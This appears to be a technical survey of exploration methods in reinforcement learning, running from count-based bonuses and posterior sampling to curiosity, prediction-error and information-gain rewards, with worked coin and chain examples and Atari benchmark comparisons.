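The proof needs large constants. Over a million steps on the 20-step chain, with δ = 0.05, an action keeps the maximum score of 20 until the agent has tried it about 24,000 times. Before that, all the scores are equal and the simple bonus gives the agent no direction. Anyone using UCBVI on a small problem would need to shrink the bonus, and the proof would no longer apply.

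Theorists are still refining the method. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, removed the remaining logarithmic factors from the expected regret when the number of episodes is large enough. They studied MDPs whose transitions can differ at each step of the episode, where the best possible rate over K episodes is √(H³SAK). Standard bonuses contain a fixed logarithm, chosen so that estimates almost never fall below the true values, and this extra optimism adds to regret. Zamir and colleagues made the logarithm shrink as visits accumulate. Their estimates can then be too low, so they had to prove that these errors add little regret as they carry over into the estimates for earlier steps.

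All of these algorithms keep a separate record for every state and action. *An Empirical Study of Exploration Strategies for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Yasui, 2020) compared methods that learn values directly, without a model to plan with. It tested them in six small environments, each built around a different difficulty, and only one method did consistently well in all six. Methods that added a bonus to the value estimates tended to explore much better than those that added one to the reward, probably because, without planning, a reward bonus has to spread backwards through many separate updates before it affects choices many steps earlier.

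### One guess per episode

Posterior sampling extends Thompson sampling from bandits to MDPs. Strens proposed it in 2000, and *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) analysed its regret. The agent starts with a prior over possible MDPs. At the start of each episode, it draws one MDP from its posterior, computes the best policy for that MDP and follows it until the episode ends. It then updates the posterior with what it observed.

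In the boat example, half the draws contain treasure until the agent learns what is in the chest. After such a draw, it heads for the chest as an optimistic agent would, so the expected learning time is at most 2N episodes, or 40 on a grid of 20 rows.

The agent must keep the same draw for the whole episode. If it already knew how to go right but drew a new MDP at every step, it would go right on the half of draws that contain treasure and left on the other half, which contain a bomb. It would reach the chest only if 20 draws in a row contained treasure, which happens on average once in 1,048,576 episodes.

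Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, reported that posterior sampling performed much better than UCRL2 in simulations. It also needs only one plausible MDP per episode, whereas an optimistic algorithm has to find the best of all the plausible MDPs. But its early guarantees were weaker in that they bounded regret averaged over the prior, as the bound for IDS does, while the bounds for UCRL2 and UCBVI hold for each MDP separately.

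### Random actions in deep reinforcement learning

When states are images that almost never repeat, deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to estimate values or choose actions, so what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones. The deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari games this way in the 2010s. Its network estimates the value of each action, and training moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. DQN explored using the ε-greedy rule.

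Random actions worked better on Atari than the chain example suggests. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) point out in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* that in many of these games, small rewards always lie on the way to the best policy, so an agent can learn a long sequence of actions one piece at a time. They add that random actions would be hopeless if the games gave a small immediate reward for dying.

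Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly in whatever direction increases expected return. This can make a policy nearly deterministic before it has tried much else, a problem that researchers training language models call entropy collapse. The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions:

$$J_\alpha(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right], \qquad \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s)$$

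The temperature α sets how much reward the agent should give up to make its choices more varied. With two actions, entropy is highest at ln 2, or about 0.69, when each has probability one half, and it is zero when the policy always picks the same one. Some methods add only the current state's entropy to each update, not future entropy. For a single choice between actions with values Q, the policy that maximises expected value plus α times entropy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), which is the rule for Boltzmann exploration.

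The entropy term depends only on the policy's probabilities, not on what the agent has yet to learn. Like ε-greedy and Boltzmann exploration, it therefore doesn't distinguish the diner's erratic restaurants from the untried ones. Before the agent finds the reward on the 20-step chain, all sequences of presses have the same return, so the entropy bonus makes it press at random. The agent still succeeds on average once in 1,048,576 episodes, and a higher temperature can't help because the policy is already as random as possible.

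The bonus can also reduce the agent's reward after it has learned the whole chain. If there is no discounting and the policy can see how many presses remain, the best policy under J_α gives each sequence a probability proportional to e^(return/α). At α = 0.1, it presses the one rewarded sequence in only about 2 per cent of episodes, because the entropy bonus for spreading probability over the other 1,048,575 sequences outweighs the lost reward. At α = 0.05, it succeeds in 99.8 per cent of episodes. The designer therefore has to choose the temperature carefully or lower it during training.

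Noisy networks, which Fortunato and colleagues introduced in 2017, add randomness to the network's weights. Each noisy weight has the form μ + σε, where ε is random noise and the agent learns both μ and σ by gradient descent. If the agent keeps the same noise for many steps, its behaviour changes consistently over those steps instead of varying randomly at each one. The agent can also learn to reduce σ where noise makes its predictions worse. But this training doesn't ensure that σ matches the agent's epistemic uncertainty, so the noise may fade before the agent has learned enough, or persist after it has.

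### Bootstrapped DQN and the chain

Bootstrapped DQN adapts posterior sampling to deep networks. Its network has several output heads, ten in the Atari experiments, each with its own estimate of every action's value. The agent picks one head at random at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. The heads start from different random weights and are trained on separate targets, so their estimates tend to differ for actions the agent has rarely tried. If one head overestimates the value of an untried action far along the chain, training carries that estimate back to earlier states, and the agent moves towards the action in episodes where it follows that head.

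Osband, Blundell and colleagues tested exploration with distant rewards on chains of N states, with episodes of N + 9 steps. They allowed 2,000 episodes and counted a chain as solved after 100 episodes with the best possible return. By their conservative estimate, a method without deep exploration needs at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average, which exceeds the limit from N = 22 onwards. Only bootstrapped DQN performed well on long chains, and a variant with the same network that picked a new head at every step did not.

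The gain was smaller on 49 Atari games, which the researchers hadn't designed to require deep exploration. Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30 per cent faster than DQN on average, but its best scores were roughly the same. In these experiments all ten heads learned from the same data, so their disagreement came mostly from their random starting weights. Osband, Blundell and colleagues warned that this wouldn't be enough in every setting.

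The quality of such approximations is still a concern. *Priors Matter* (2025), on Bayesian versions of deep Q-learning, explains that an agent explores too much if its approximate posterior narrows too slowly, and too little if it narrows too fast. An agent that explores too little could stop heading for the end of the chain before ever reaching it.

Rifaki's *Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Reading List*, last updated in August 2026, includes bootstrapped DQN and noisy networks among its ten key papers. This is better evidence that researchers still study these methods than that engineers still use them. Researchers have also adapted posterior sampling for agents built on large pretrained models. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) replaces the posterior with a written summary of a language model's knowledge and remaining uncertainty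 about its environment. In its experiments, the agent retained the original algorithm's efficient exploration. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots controlled by models that take written instructions. Each sampled prompt fixes a policy for a whole attempt, and a second model uses the results to revise which prompts to try next.

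## Bonuses for visiting rarely seen states

The bonus in UCBVI shrinks with the square root of a visit count. Strehl and Littman analysed a simpler bonus of the same shape in 2008. For taking action a in state s, the agent adds

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

to the reward, where N(s,a) is the number of times it has done so before and β sets the size of the bonus.

The square root makes the bonus shrink at the same rate as the error in the agent's estimates. The typical error in an average of N independent observations is proportional to 1/√N, so after 100 tries both the error and the bonus are about a tenth of what they were after one. A bonus of β/N would have fallen to a hundredth, and the agent could abandon an action while its estimate was still badly wrong. Kolter and Ng proved that no bonus shrinking as fast as β/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, as *Unifying Count-Based Exploration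 and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) notes.

Counting visits works only if states repeat, and images rarely do. Bellemare and colleagues reduced each Atari frame to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, which still allows about 10^1593 different images. An exact count is therefore 0 for almost every image the agent meets, so these images all give the same bonus. A useful method has to count two frames as nearly the same state when they differ only in the position of a passing enemy.

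### From a probability to a count

Bellemare and colleagues got such a count from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each image on the basis of the images it has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability the model gives to an image, and ρ′ the probability it gives to the same image after training on it once more. If the model simply kept a tally, ρ would be the image's count divided by the total, and one more sighting would add 1 to both. The researchers required the same of an imaginary count N̂ and total n̂:

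$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}}{\hat{n}}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat{N}+1}{\hat{n}+1}$$

These are two equations in two unknowns, and solving them gives the pseudo-count:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

Suppose the model gives an image a probability of 0.02 and raises it to 0.03 after one update on that image. The pseudo-count, N̂, is 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01, or 1.94, even if the agent has never seen that exact image before. If the probability instead rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the pseudo-count is only 0.01. A large relative increase means the image was unlike anything the model had learned. The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), so the agent earns about 0.04 in the first case and 0.35 in the second.

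Their model predicted each pixel from neighbouring pixels above and to the left. In a test on Freeway, a game in which the player guides a chicken across a road, the chicken spent about 140,000 frames at the start position and 1,285 at the far side. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, but they were higher for the more frequent event and grew roughly in line with the true counts.

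The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, a game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player earns the first reward only after climbing down a ladder, jumping to a pole and then to a platform, climbing down again, jumping over an enemy, climbing another ladder and taking a key. DQN with ε-greedy exploration scored 0 after 200 million frames.

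With the bonus, Bellemare and colleagues' DQN agent had seen 15 rooms after 50 million frames, compared with two without it. Its average score was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently reached 6,600. Besides adding the bonus, the researchers trained the value estimates partly on the full return of each episode, which carries a reward back over many steps at once. Without this second change, the agent still explored much more than one with no bonus, but its performance soon collapsed.

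### Novelty as a prediction error

Random network distillation, or RND, needs no density model. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, started with a neural network f whose weights they set at random and never changed. It turns each image into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. A second network, f̂, learns to predict those numbers from the images the agent has seen, and the bonus is its squared error:

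$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \left\lVert \hat{f}(s) - f(s) \right\rVert^2$$

A trained network usually makes smaller errors on images like those it trained on, so its error is low in familiar places and high in new ones. The numbers it must predict depend only on the current image, so the agent is not drawn to noise, as it can be with some bonuses based on predicting what happens next.

In principle, the predictor f̂ could learn to copy f perfectly and give no bonus anywhere, even in rooms the agent had never entered. Burda and colleagues tested for this using images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose. The error therefore still measured novelty after ordinary training.

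The scale of the error varies between games and over time, so the researchers divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much its returns varied. They also gave the agent two value estimates, or "heads", one for extrinsic return and one for intrinsic return, and added them:

$$V(s) = V_E(s) + V_I(s)$$

With two heads, the designer can treat game over differently for each reward. If intrinsic return stopped at game over, the agent would avoid a risky jump into a possible secret room, because dying would end all future novelty rewards. Burda and colleagues therefore let intrinsic return continue into the next game. Extrinsic return had to stop at game over, since otherwise the agent might collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and start again. Bellemare and colleagues had seen a related effect with another learning algorithm. Their agent averaged 1,127 points on Montezuma's Revenge,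 but only 143 when training treated each lost life as the end of an episode.

The heads can also use different discount factors. The best agents used 0.999 for extrinsic reward and 0.99 for intrinsic reward, so a key 500 steps away kept 61 per cent of its value, while a novel room at the same distance kept less than 1 per cent. Raising the extrinsic factor to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but raising the intrinsic factor as well made it worse. The second head wasn't useful in itself, since agents with one head did slightly better than agents with two when both returns stopped at game over.

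After about 2 billion frames, RND averaged 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. In a separate experiment, one run visited all 24 rooms of the first level, completed the level and scored 17,500. RND also scored 1,859 on Venture, where the algorithm without a bonus scored 0. It found no positive reward in Pitfall! and did no better on Solaris than the algorithm without a bonus.

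Finishing the first level of Montezuma's Revenge requires more planning than the bonus encourages. The level has four keys and six doors, each key works once, and the last room is behind two doors, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. The RND agent only rarely found this strategy. The bonus also rewards rare states whether or not the agent learns anything useful from them. Once the agent had collected the rewards it could reach reliably, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments are rare in its experience.

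*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identifies two weaknesses of RND: it depends on a suitable initialisation of the random network, and its signal disappears as the predictor improves. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses inconsistency in the bonus by drawing the target network's outputs from a normal distribution.

### Novelty within an episode and over a lifetime

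A fading bonus can leave exploration unfinished. Suppose an agent reaches a junction and spends a long time in the left-hand passage. By the time it has fully explored that passage, the route to the junction is also familiar and earns almost no bonus, so the bonus no longer draws the agent back to try the right-hand passage.

Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, dealt with this by adding a bonus that resets every episode. The agent stores the states it has visited in the current episode. It compares each new state with the most similar stored ones, adds up the similarities to get an approximate count n, and receives a bonus of 1/√n. The agent can therefore earn a bonus for returning to a familiar junction in a new episode, but it earns very little for circling that junction within the same episode.

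The comparison uses a learned description of each image. A network learns to predict which action led from one image to the next, and this training favours keeping the features that the agent's actions affect and dropping the rest.

The full bonus also depends on novelty over the agent's lifetime:

$$r^{\text{int}}_t = r^{\text{episodic}}_t \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\},\, 5\}$$

Here α is the RND error, scaled to equal 1 when the error is average. If a state's error is two standard deviations above average, α is 3 and its episodic bonus is tripled. A very familiar state still gets its full episodic bonus.

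Since this bonus never runs out, the agent needs some way to stop exploring. Badia and colleagues trained 32 policies in a single network, with bonus weights β from 0 to 0.3. The policy with β = 0 is trained to maximise only the game's score, and the researchers used it for their reported results. It benefits from features that the network learned while the other policies explored.

Never Give Up averaged 10,400 on Montezuma's Revenge and 8,400 on Pitfall! after 35 billion frames. The same learning algorithm without a bonus scored 2,300 and −3.5. According to Badia and colleagues, no earlier algorithm had scored above zero on Pitfall! without human demonstrations, hand-made features or manipulating the state of the game. In Pong, where rewards are frequent, an agent with a single exploring policy lost with −9.4, while the family of 32 policies scored 19.6 out of a possible 21. On some games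 with frequent rewards, the family did worse than the algorithm without a bonus, for example scoring 533 against 838 on Breakout.

Never Give Up split episodes equally among its policies, although games differ in how much exploration they need. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) treats the choice of policy as a bandit problem. Each arm is a policy with its own bonus weight and discount factor, and the arm's reward is the game score for an episode. These rewards change as the policies learn, so the bandit computes upper confidence bounds from only the last 160 episodes. During training it also picks an arm at random half the time. The agent also uses separate networks for intrinsic and extrinsic values instead of one shared network, which made learning more stable.

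Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the set. Exploration was only part of the reason. In Skiing, for example, the penalty for missing a gate arrives only at the end of the run, so it is hard to work out which action caused it. To help with such games, Agent57 could use longer discount horizons and trained its memory over longer sequences.

Agent57 reached its final scores after 90 billion frames, or about 48 years of play at 60 frames a second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, a more efficient successor. On the game Alien, MEME averaged about 83,700 points after 1 billion frames. Agent57 averaged about 3,100 after the same number of frames and about 252,900 after 90 billion.

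### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, solves the junction problem by storing a way back to the states it has reached. It keeps these states in an archive, grouping similar ones together. It repeatedly chooses a state from the archive, returns there without exploring on the way, and then takes random actions. If it finds a new state, or a better route to an old one, it updates the archive. The original version could return by restoring a saved state of the game. A second phase then trained a policy to reproduce the best runs reliably when the game included randomness.

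Even a crude version of this works well on the 20-step chain. Suppose the agent picks an archived position at random, returns to it and presses a random button. If the archive holds k positions, the agent picks the furthest one with probability 1/k and then presses the correct button half the time, so the next advance takes 2k attempts on average. Reaching the end takes about 420 attempts, while pressing random buttons from the start takes more than a million episodes.

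Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, cite a score of 400,000 for Go-Explore on Montezuma's Revenge, far higher than any bonus method's. But Go-Explore's conditions were easier. In their paper on Agent57, Badia and colleagues class it among methods that avoid the exploration problem by using hand-made features, knowledge of the game or other special help. A robot also can't restore a saved state of the world, so it would have to learn a policy for getting back to that state.

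*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) also argues for separating search from policy training. A policy trained on a novelty bonus has to keep adapting as states become familiar and the reward changes, which takes a lot of data. The paper proposes using uncertainty to guide a tree search instead.

### Beyond Montezuma's Revenge

By the late 2010s, scores on Montezuma's Revenge had risen greatly, but the learning algorithms and the amount of training had changed along with the bonuses. Without a bonus, Burda and colleagues' agent scored 2,497, slightly more than Bellemare and colleagues' agent had scored with a bonus after 50 million frames. Taïga and colleagues therefore tested several bonuses with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. They trained every agent for 200 million frames and averaged the results over five runs.

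These are the results on the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues had classed as hard to explore with sparse rewards:

| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts | RND | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,435 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,338 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −6.5 | −1.8 | −15.7 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 19,422 | 4,340 |
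| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,684 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,646 |

Both bonuses helped greatly on Montezuma's Revenge, where RND was barely better than the older pseudo-counts. On Gravitar, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture, ε-greedy beat them both. The results on Freeway and Pitfall! do little to distinguish the methods, since all of them did equally well on Freeway and none found the rewards in Pitfall! The Private Eye averages may be unreliable, because ε-greedy had scored only 128 there after 50 million frames.

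Across all 60 Atari games, the bonuses helped on a few and hurt about as much on others. Pseudo-counts raised the score on Seaquest from about 16,000 to 27,000, but on Elevator Action they reduced it from about 76,000 to zero. Only noisy networks, which add no bonus, improved significantly on ε-greedy overall. The researchers had tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, so they tried tuning pseudo-counts and RND on five other games instead, but the results were similar. Training for a billion frames didn't make the bonuses more effective on the hard games either.

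One possible explanation is that Rainbow already learns efficiently from rare successes, because it replays surprising experiences more often. The games were labelled "hard" because DQN with ε-greedy failed on them, and Rainbow, a better learner, did not need a bonus for some of them.

The comparison was less fair to RND as a complete method. In an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that they used only RND's bonus, without other techniques that had been critical to its performance. But the Never Give Up experiments show a similar pattern with a different learning algorithm and far more training. Adding RND raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge from 2,300 to 10,400 and helped a little on Gravitar and Venture, but it lowered the score on Private Eye from 32,500 to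 19,500 and on Solaris from 6,000 to 4,300. Never Give Up's own bonus did much better on Private Eye, so a game where one bonus fails won't necessarily defeat every other bonus.

Which bonus works also depends on whether the environment stays the same. Montezuma's Revenge has the same rooms in every episode, so a lifetime record shows which ones the agent has rarely visited. If each episode takes place in a new building, that record is little help in choosing where to go next. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) tested a combination of lifetime and episodic bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and on Habitat, a simulator of many realistic indoor scenes. The combination nearly matched RND on Montezuma's Revenge. On Habitat, it beat the lifetime bonus but not the episodic one.

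Recent studies have paid more attention to such differences. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares bonuses by the diversity of the behaviour they produce, and cites earlier evidence that episodic bonuses matter more than lifetime ones in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds that can change between episodes. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) tests two episodic bonuses against a control with none. One of them, E3B, is

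$$b_t = \phi(o_t)^{\top} C_{t-1}^{-1}\, \phi(o_t)$$

where φ(o) is a list of learned features of an observation and C summarises the features seen so far in the episode, plus a small constant λ along its diagonal. If each state had a separate feature of its own, the bonus would be 1/(N + λ), with N the number of earlier visits in that episode. With shared features, a visit to one state also lowers the bonus for similar ones.

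When a bonus is added to the reward, the agent receives it only after visiting a state, so it may have no reason to make the first visit. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this weakness by adding a bonus directly to the value estimates instead. The bonus is based on the errors of a group of networks and can make even actions the agent has never tried look attractive. The paper tests the method on classic control problems and Atari games.

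## Curiosity terms that reward surprise or learning

Curiosity terms depend on how well the agent can predict what happens next, whereas novelty bonuses depend on how often it has met a state or others like it. Suppose an agent has walked through a room a hundred times without pulling the lever on the wall. A bonus based on visits to the room would be small by now, but a curiosity term can still reward the agent for pulling the lever if it can't predict what will happen.

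To compute such a reward, the agent needs a model that predicts the next observation, which it trains alongside its policy. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) describes his first such system, from 1990, which rewarded the agent in proportion to the model's error. He had assumed that the model would improve wherever its error was high. Later methods mostly try to handle cases where the error is high but the model doesn't improve.

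### Predicting the results of actions

An agent rewarded for its errors in predicting pixels can keep watching things that don't matter. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict the position of every leaf, so the agent can go on earning reward by watching the tree. They wanted the model to predict only what the agent controls, such as its own position, and what can affect the agent, such as another vehicle.

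Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM, contains three networks. An encoder φ turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. An inverse model looks at the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. A forward model takes the features of the first image and the action, and predicts the features of the second. The agent's intrinsic reward is the forward model's error:

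$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\left\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2$$

Here φ̂ is the prediction and η sets the size of the reward.

As in Never Give Up, the encoder learns its features by being trained with the inverse model to predict the agent's action. The leaves don't help predict the action, so the features tend to exclude them. This training also prevents a degenerate solution. If the encoder were trained only to reduce the forward model's error, it could map every image to the same numbers, and the error would be zero everywhere.

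But another vehicle's movements may not help to identify the agent's action either. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) warn in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that features learned this way may omit important things that the agent can't immediately affect.

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a nine-room maze from the game Doom, where the only reward was for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the best route, it always found the vest with ICM and never found it without curiosity. The same was true when white noise covered 40 per cent of each image, although a version that predicted pixels did much worse with the noise. When the agent started 350 steps away, it found the vest only with the full module, and in only 66 per cent of runs, which presumably means two of the three runs given to each method.

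Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It got through more than 30 per cent of the first level, then met a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. The agent kept falling in, so it never earned the reward for seeing the unfamiliar scenery on the other side. The curiosity reward can also run out when an agent can't get past such a point. When they took a policy trained on the first level and trained it further on the third, again with curiosity alone, its average distance fell from 319 to 98. The agent already knew the part of the level it could reach, so it earned almost no reward and its policy deteriorated.

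The larger study by Burda and colleagues covered 54 environments, and again the agents saw no game reward. They outscored a random player in 75 per cent of the Atari games when they used features from an inverse model, and in 70 per cent when they used features from a random, untrained encoder. The researchers suggest that these scores are partly a result of game design, because designers tend to put new sights where the player makes progress. In Breakout, for example, hitting more bricks produces more complicated patterns, while losing the last life brings back the familiar starting pattern. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

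### The noisy TV

A television that shows random pictures is a permanent source of prediction errors. Researchers had long used this as a thought experiment, and Burda and colleagues built it in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the room furthest from the start. Before they added the TV, an agent without curiosity never found the goal, while one with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. They then added the TV and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel.

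The TV drastically slowed learning with both random features and features from an inverse model. In long enough runs, some of the agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

ICM's features had coped with white noise because the noise was unrelated to the agent's actions. In the maze, the agent can change the picture with a remote control. A change of picture is good evidence that the agent has just pressed the button, so the picture helps the inverse model infer the agent's action, and the features therefore encode the noise.

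A better forward model wouldn't solve the problem, because an outcome can stay surprising after the agent has nothing left to learn about it. Suppose an agent can toss two coins. It knows that the first is fair, and it considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely for the second. Its reward is surprise, −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the result. Before the first toss, it gives heads a probability of one half for either coin, so it earns 1 bit whichever coin it tosses. If the second coin then comes up heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, the next toss still earns 1 bit, although the agent has now learned all it needs to know about that coin. The fair coin also earns 1 bit per toss, although the agent never had anything to learn about it.

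The expected surprise under a perfect model equals the entropy of the outcome, so random outcomes stay surprising however well the agent models them. Burda and colleagues add that prediction errors also persist in an environment that isn't truly random if the model is too weak or the agent can't see everything relevant. They did not observe the problem in their ordinary games.

As a possible fix, *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) proposes keeping prediction error but estimating how much of it comes from the environment's randomness. The agent also needs data for that estimate, and after only a few observations it can't easily tell randomness from what it hasn't yet learned. Random network distillation instead avoids predicting the next image.

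### Learning progress

In 1991, Schmidhuber changed the reward from the model's error to its improvement. An agent in a completely dark room soon predicts everything it sees, and one in front of white noise never will. Neither can improve, so neither earns anything. His later version measures improvement by compression. If C(h; M) is the number of bits that model M needs to describe the agent's history h, the reward for an update is

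$$r^{\text{int}} = C(h; M_{\text{old}}) - C(h; M_{\text{new}})$$

Both models describe the same history, so a run of unpredictable observations doesn't in itself bring any reward.

If the second coin actually lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the agent's average surprise falls from 1 bit per toss to 0.47 as it learns this. If its reward is the drop in average surprise, it earns 0.53 bits in total and then nothing more. The coin it knows to be fair never earns it anything. A coin that turns out to be fair also earns nothing overall, because the agent predicts it no better at the end than at the start. Yet the agent has learned that the coin is not heavily biased, which it had thought possible at first.

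The main cost is in comparing the models. Running both over the whole history after every update soon becomes impractical, and in 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no feasible way to measure learning progress. A cheaper method, which *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025) uses in a study of exploration by simulated zebrafish, keeps a second copy of the forward model that changes slowly:

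$$\theta_{\text{old}} \leftarrow 0.99\,\theta_{\text{old}} + 0.01\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

The θs are the weights of the two models, and the old model lags roughly 100 updates behind the new one. The reward is the old model's error minus the new model's error. On a noisy TV, both models eventually predict equally badly, so the reward is close to zero. This method needs only one more model and one more prediction per step, but it measures progress only over a short recent period.

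Progress also depends on what the model can learn. Schmidhuber mentions the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which look random to a simple statistical learner. An agent with such a learner would stop exploring them. It could also abandon a difficult skill if its first thousand attempts brought no measurable improvement.

### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to train several models and reward the agent for going where their predictions differ. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five forward models. Each started from different random weights and learned from its own random sample of the agent's data. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

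$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left\lVert f_i(x_t,a_t) - \bar{f}(x_t,a_t)\right\rVert^2$$

where f_i is the prediction of model i, f̄ is the average prediction and k is the number of models.

In unfamiliar places the models disagree, like the heads of bootstrapped DQN. Where the outcome is random, each model learns to predict the average outcome, so the disagreement fades. For example, after 100 tosses of a fair coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, the predictions of five models that each average their own resample of the results will have a variance of about 0.002. The squared error in predicting a toss will still be about 0.25, and will stay near that level even with more tosses.

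Pathak and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. A zero was always followed by another zero, and a one by a random digit from two to nine. With enough data, disagreement fell almost to zero in both cases, while prediction error remained higher for the ones. In the maze, the two methods did about equally well without the TV, but disagreement did better with it. Disagreement also did better on Atari games in which the console randomly repeated the agent's previous action.

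The variance doesn't depend on what happens next, so the agent can compute it before acting. The researchers used this to adjust the policy by gradient descent through the models, instead of estimating the effect of each action by trial and error. They trained a robot arm this way with fewer than 1,000 interactions. On objects it had never seen, the arm made contact in about 67 per cent of its attempts, compared with 17 per cent for random actions and 1 per cent for a policy trained on prediction error. The prediction-error policy was also trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the gap reflects differences in both training method and reward.

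An ensemble of models needs more parameters than a single model. In the experiments of *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the disagreement ensemble had 26.47 million parameters, while ICM had 2.65 million in its forward model and another 2.21 million for learning features.

Disagreement between models is useful only if it tracks what the agent doesn't know. When Pathak and colleagues replaced the separate models with dropout, which gets varied predictions by switching off random parts of a single network, the agent did worse on the noisy Atari games. Models with the same architecture can also agree on a wrong answer, and the agent then stops investigating something it hasn't understood. Models that predict only averages can miss some of the agent's ignorance too. For example, a machine that always pays 0.5 has the same average payout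 as one that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the models would agree even if the agent had no idea which machine it was facing.

### Information gain

Information gain rewards the change in the agent's beliefs directly. Let Θ stand for the unknown facts about how the environment works, and h for the agent's history so far. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, define the value of an action as the mutual information between the next state and Θ, which equals the expected divergence between the posterior after seeing that state and the one before:

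$$I(s_{t+1};\Theta \mid h, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\left[D\big(p(\theta\mid h,a_t,s_{t+1})\,\big\|\,p(\theta\mid h)\big)\right]$$

For the coin that the agent knows to be fair, no result changes its beliefs, so the information gain is zero from the first toss. For the unknown coin, the agent starts with a probability density of 1 at every chance of heads θ. If the first toss comes up heads, the density becomes 2θ, and the gain is

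$$\int_0^1 2\theta\,\log_2(2\theta)\,d\theta = 1 - \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

Tails gives the same amount. After n tosses, the expected gain from the next one is roughly 0.72/n bits, since a single result hardly moves a posterior that already rests on many. If half the tosses so far have come up heads, the expected rewards in bits are:

| Coin and reward | First toss | After 100 tosses | After 1,000 tosses |
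|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair, surprise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown bias, surprise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Known to be fair, information gain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown bias, information gain | 0.28 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

Over the first 1,000 tosses, the fair coin produces a total of 1,000 bits of surprise, while the agent can expect to gain only about 4 bits of information from the unknown coin.

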